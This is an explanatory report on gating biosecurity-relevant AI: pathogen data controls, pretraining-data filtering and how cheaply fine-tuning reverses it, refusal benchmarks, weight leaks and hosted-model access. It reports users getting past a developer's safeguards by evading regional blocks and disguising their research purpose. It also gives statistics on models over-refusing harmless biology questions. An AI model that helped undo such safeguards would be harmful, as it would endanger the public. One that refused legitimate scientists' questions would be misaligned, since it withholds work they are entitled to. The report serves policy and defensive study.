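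Bloomfield and colleagues want the US government to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting any, a committee would check that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. The deadlines and appeals respond to complaints about the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to consider a request, and some researchers have found their decisions arbitrary. The new rules would also apply to privately funded scientists, whom many US research-safety rules don't cover.

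Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed only data controls in general, at a meeting 50 years after the Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, and the five levels are a proposal for designing such controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

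### Putting back what developers left out

Developers of biological models often publish the weights but leave data on dangerous viruses out of training. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have cited this filtering to justify open release. Three studies tested whether other people can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on new data.

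Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of DNA, on 110 harmful human viruses, not including the virus that causes COVID-19. The fine-tuned model could still identify mutations that help that virus escape immunity slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing specialized tool scored 0.8, so someone seeking to misuse Evo 2 would have gained nothing on this task by fine-tuning it.

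Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also worked with Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Fine-tuning restored its ability to predict a virus's genetic sequence in less than an hour of computing on one processor if the new data included the virus's close relatives. For viruses more distantly related to those in the data, it restored the ability only partly or not at all. They also found that Evo 2 held some useful information about viruses before any fine-tuning.

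Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected them otherwise. Larger models lost more ability and cost more to restore, but restoring even the largest cost less than $80 in computing.

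That figure leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. This is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant data are already public, but obtaining gated data could be the main cost. Filtering is therefore a much better safeguard if the data stay scarce, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data would make publishing models less worrying.

Other results also favor a gate on data. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some families of viruses out of the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families alone. Data on the other families evidently couldn't make up for what was missing. They call this "encouraging" for data controls. *ViroBench* (2026), a comparison of 66 models of genetic sequences, found that the variety of viruses in the training data mattered more than model size.

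A data gate would still be leaky. Maiwald and colleagues' models regained some of their lost ability after further training on non-viral proteins. All these studies measured performance on prediction tasks, and nobody knows how that translates into an ability to cause harm. A gate also can't recall the virus sequences that are already public, and other groups deliberately train specialized models on them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes one such model, LucaVirus. A gate is therefore most useful for new measurements of what mutations do.

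Nobody has published a leak rate for such data. If 200 people can use a dataset, Grimes's higher estimate of how often people leak secrets implies that it would leak after about 20 years on average. If they leaked as often as a group of 1,000 holders that leaked a file within a week, it would take about five weeks. A trusted research environment should bring the time closer to 20 years because its users never have a file to pass on. Four years is a plausible guess for such an environment. If another laboratory would also need about four years to produce similar data, the gate gives two years of full protection on average, since protection ends when either event happens. That is more than three times the longest lag AISI measured for open-weight models' hacking skills.

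Biological defenses such as vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to prepare than a software fix, so governments would have to use those two years deliberately. An outbreak could also end the gate's protection early. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because health workers need the data quickly. That seems right, but nobody could restore the restrictions afterwards.

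### Tests for dangerous capabilities

People can learn something dangerous from a leaked test, and the test can stop working if developers train their models on its questions.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots refuse dangerous biological questions and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get answers |
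|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens | Only vetted researchers who check whether safeguards work |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods that a misuser could also exploit, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
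| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues also recommend that developers remove the material in the top tier from training data. The researchers share their prompts on request with organizations that have a track record in AI safety research. They withheld the name of one topic in the top tier because most of the 52 models they tested answered every question about it, and naming it would show misusers where the models' safeguards are weakest.

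The prompts probably add little danger of their own. The most permissive model, an open-weight one, answered 379 of the 398 prompts it should have refused, so its users can already ask it their own questions. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. The prompts could still help someone who doesn't know what to ask, since they reflect specialists' views of which questions matter.

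Correct answers are more hazardous. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to solve practical problems in virus laboratories, so it needs a reliable answer key. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that virologists answering questions within their own areas got 22.1% right, while the leading model got 43.8%. A leaked key would therefore reveal practical advice that most specialists lack.

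Researchers disagree about how much to withhold from biological evaluations. Black and colleagues omit details of their methods and share their code only on request. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their weights, filtered data or fine-tuning code. Wei and colleagues posted their test code publicly. Publishing code is easier to defend when the tests are built on public virus databases and published measurements, although it may still save a misuser some work.

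A request form does less to protect the test itself, because it admits the people most likely to train on the questions. Model developers are among BioTIER's intended users. They can also receive the prompts without requesting them, because anyone who tests a hosted model sends the prompts to its developer's servers. BioTIER's evaluation ran each prompt ten times on each model, and the models came from ten developers. The saved answers may need a gate too, since Bahuguna found that models restate gated questions in their reasoning.

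Marshall and colleagues withheld some prompts to detect this kind of leak. If a model refuses many more of the released prompts than of the hidden ones, its developer probably trained on the released ones. In an invented example, a model refuses 95% of 398 released prompts and 75% of 100 hidden ones. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so this 20-point gap would be strong evidence of a leak, while a 5-point gap could easily be luck.

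Training on a refusal test teaches the model to refuse those requests, but it also makes the model look safer than it is. A similar problem affects WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge that developers also use as a guide to what a model should unlearn. A low score may then mean only that the model has lost the knowledge on the test.

Test makers can replace leaked questions, which may take months but is much easier than recovering from a leak of weights or virus data. A simple request form is probably enough for prompts, but answer keys to practical laboratory questions need the same care as other hazardous data.

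### Weights of highly capable models

A developer whose weights leak loses its safeguards and its power to withdraw the model. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a response to that statement on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open-weight models with this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, with no attack in most years and a pandemic that kills millions in a few.

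The estimate starts from COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. The author guesses that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. The author expects rare, very large disasters to account for much of the risk, partly because one attack could inspire others, and calls the estimate quite uncertain.

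The estimate compares open release with a world where no such model has open weights and hosted models have strong safeguards. Current hosted models' safeguards are weaker than that. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading hosted models in July 2026, the four together answered about 60% of the prompts they should have refused, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, added nothing to that total. Some people could therefore get dangerous help without any weights, so a leak of weights would add less harm than the estimate suggests.

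How much the models help is also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a randomized study of 153 people in which mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as those with only the internet. A model may therefore help someone plan an attack much more than carry it out. A later analysis argues that studies like the laboratory one understate the risk. Chatbots have also improved since mid-2025.

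Commenters on the post disagreed about how many people would try. One recalled Schneier's contest for cheap, destructive terrorist plots and noted that real terrorists hardly ever attempt such plots. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low. A third thought it suspicious that companies with money at stake keep finding that open AI is deadly, and compared this to governments' attempts to restrict encryption.

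Despite the estimate, the author would not campaign against releasing these models, because open weights let outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of AI's abilities and risks. The author puts the chance of AI taking over at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. One commenter objected that safety researchers mostly worked with small open models and had barely used the largest ones. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones without much harm to safety research. The author expected researchers to use larger models more over time.

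A gate could avoid some of this conflict. The author concedes that open weights would bring much smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Researchers could use the developer's machines to run experiments on a model's internal workings, as in a trusted research environment.

If the estimate were right, even a short delay would be valuable. A gate that held for the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models trail closed models in hacking would prevent about 33,000 to 58,000 expected deaths, assuming the lag is similar in biology, and one that leaked after a week would prevent about 1,900. These figures assume that the danger ends on a fixed date, for example when companies that make DNA to order start screening customers and orders properly. If terrorists start a week later and face no better defenses, the gate mostly postpones the deaths.

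According to the post, better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. But screening is getting harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that many screening systems look for similarity to known hazards and may miss designs that have the same function but a different sequence.

The estimate applies best to the first dangerous model that people can download. By late 2026, open-weight models have probably matched many abilities of the closed models of mid-2025, so gating another model at that level would prevent little. A gate could prevent more harm from models that speed up research into new biological weapons, where the author thinks open release is more clearly harmful.

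Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would be a weak gate for a dangerous model, since LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week of being offered to researchers on similar terms. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is safer.

Developers can prepare for a leak by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested text models trained without hazardous biological material, and the models withstood more fine-tuning than any earlier safeguard had faced in published tests. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this protection on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. The LessWrong post's guess is that filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third. GovAI's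 *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can help people undo these safeguards, so the remaining friction may shrink.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models within weeks without publishing similar tests. A developer deciding whether to gate a model could run the same test, since fine-tuning shows what a thief could do with the weights.

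### Hosted access

If someone gets unauthorized access to a hosted model, the developer can close the account, so the time it takes to notice matters more than the time to the leak. Suppose that the gate holds for 1/L years on average before each leak, and that the developer takes D years to notice and close it. Each cycle then lasts 1/L + D years, and outsiders have access for D of them:

share of time with a leak = D / (1/L + D) = LD / (1 + LD)

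With four leaks a year, a developer that notices quickly can keep the gate closed most of the time.

| Time to notice and close a leak | Share of time that outsiders have access |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 1 week | 7% |
| 2 weeks | 13% |
| 1 month | 25% |
| Never, as with a leaked file | 75% of the first year and nearly all of later years |

The forum group that got into Mythos Preview had access for at least two weeks. Other evidence about detection is mostly counts of banned accounts. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse in seven areas, including biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These counts show that the company catches some misusers, but not how many it misses. Calculating D would also require the date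 each banned user began the misuse.

McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five biological cases in which users got past this kind of gate by getting around regional blocks and disguising the purpose of their research. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

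The knowledge a user gains before losing access matters more in biology than in hacking. A hacker who attacks many organizations needs the model repeatedly, so losing access after two weeks is a real setback. In biology, someone who wants one set of instructions may need the model for only an afternoon, so it has to refuse the request in the first place.

Refusals also change without notice. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice within weeks, and its refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Over a similar period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The developer of a hosted model can quickly strengthen its gate, but can also weaken it.

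Strict safeguards for everyone burden honest users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of dangerous prompts but answered only 76.3% of harmless ones. Most of its mistakes were on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, the kind virologists and doctors are likely to ask. BioTIER would reduce this burden by letting verified scientists use its middle tier and leaving ordinary biology open to everyone.

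A strict gate around a small set of abilities should also leak less often. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model but only 50 need its hazardous abilities, and each person with access has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year. A gate around the whole model would leak about 50 times a year, while a gate around only the hazardous abilities would leak about 2.5 times. The average time to the first leak would rise from about a week to nearly five months, and the other 950 people wouldn't have to apply.

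This works only if the open part lacks the dangerous abilities. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model, so that the developer can delete that part. The developer could offer the full version to trusted users and the reduced version to everyone else. That would be safer than relying on a single model to refuse hazardous requests, because a user who bypassed the reduced version's safeguards would get less hazardous knowledge from it.

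The developer would still have to choose trusted users carefully. Marshall and colleagues warn that people may share their logins or fake their credentials, and that it is easier to verify who someone is than what they intend. Similar checks exist in other fields, but nobody has yet used them systematically for biological AI. Monitoring users matters as much as choosing them, and both are easier to do carefully with 50 users than with 1,000.

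### Comparing the four

Most entries in the table are judgments. "One case" marks an observation of a single leak.

| | New virus data | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Weights of highly capable models | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a leak | Judgment: about 4 years in a trusted research environment | Judgment: a year or two, but developers of hosted models may see prompts at the first test | One case: about a week for LLaMA, shared with researchers. Judgment: years if the developer shares no copies | One case: the same day for Mythos Preview, and at least 2 weeks before the developer closed it |
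| Time to an equivalent | Judgment: about 4 years | Judgment: months | Measured: 4 to 7 months for hacking. Judgment: similar for biology | The same as for weights |
| Harm that a leak adds | Judgment: a small chance of a catastrophe | Judgment: little from prompts, more from answer keys | Judgment: up to 100,000 expected deaths a year if no equivalent is public | Judgment: less than from weights, if the developer notices quickly |
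| Time for defenses to improve | Judgment: years | Judgment: months, by writing new questions | Judgment: weeks to months for software, years for biology | Judgment: days, once the developer notices |
| Most useful gate | Judgment: strict, with no downloads; gains most | Judgment: a request form for prompts and a strict gate for answer keys | Judgment: no copies for outsiders | Judgment: a few vetted users for hazardous abilities, and close monitoring |
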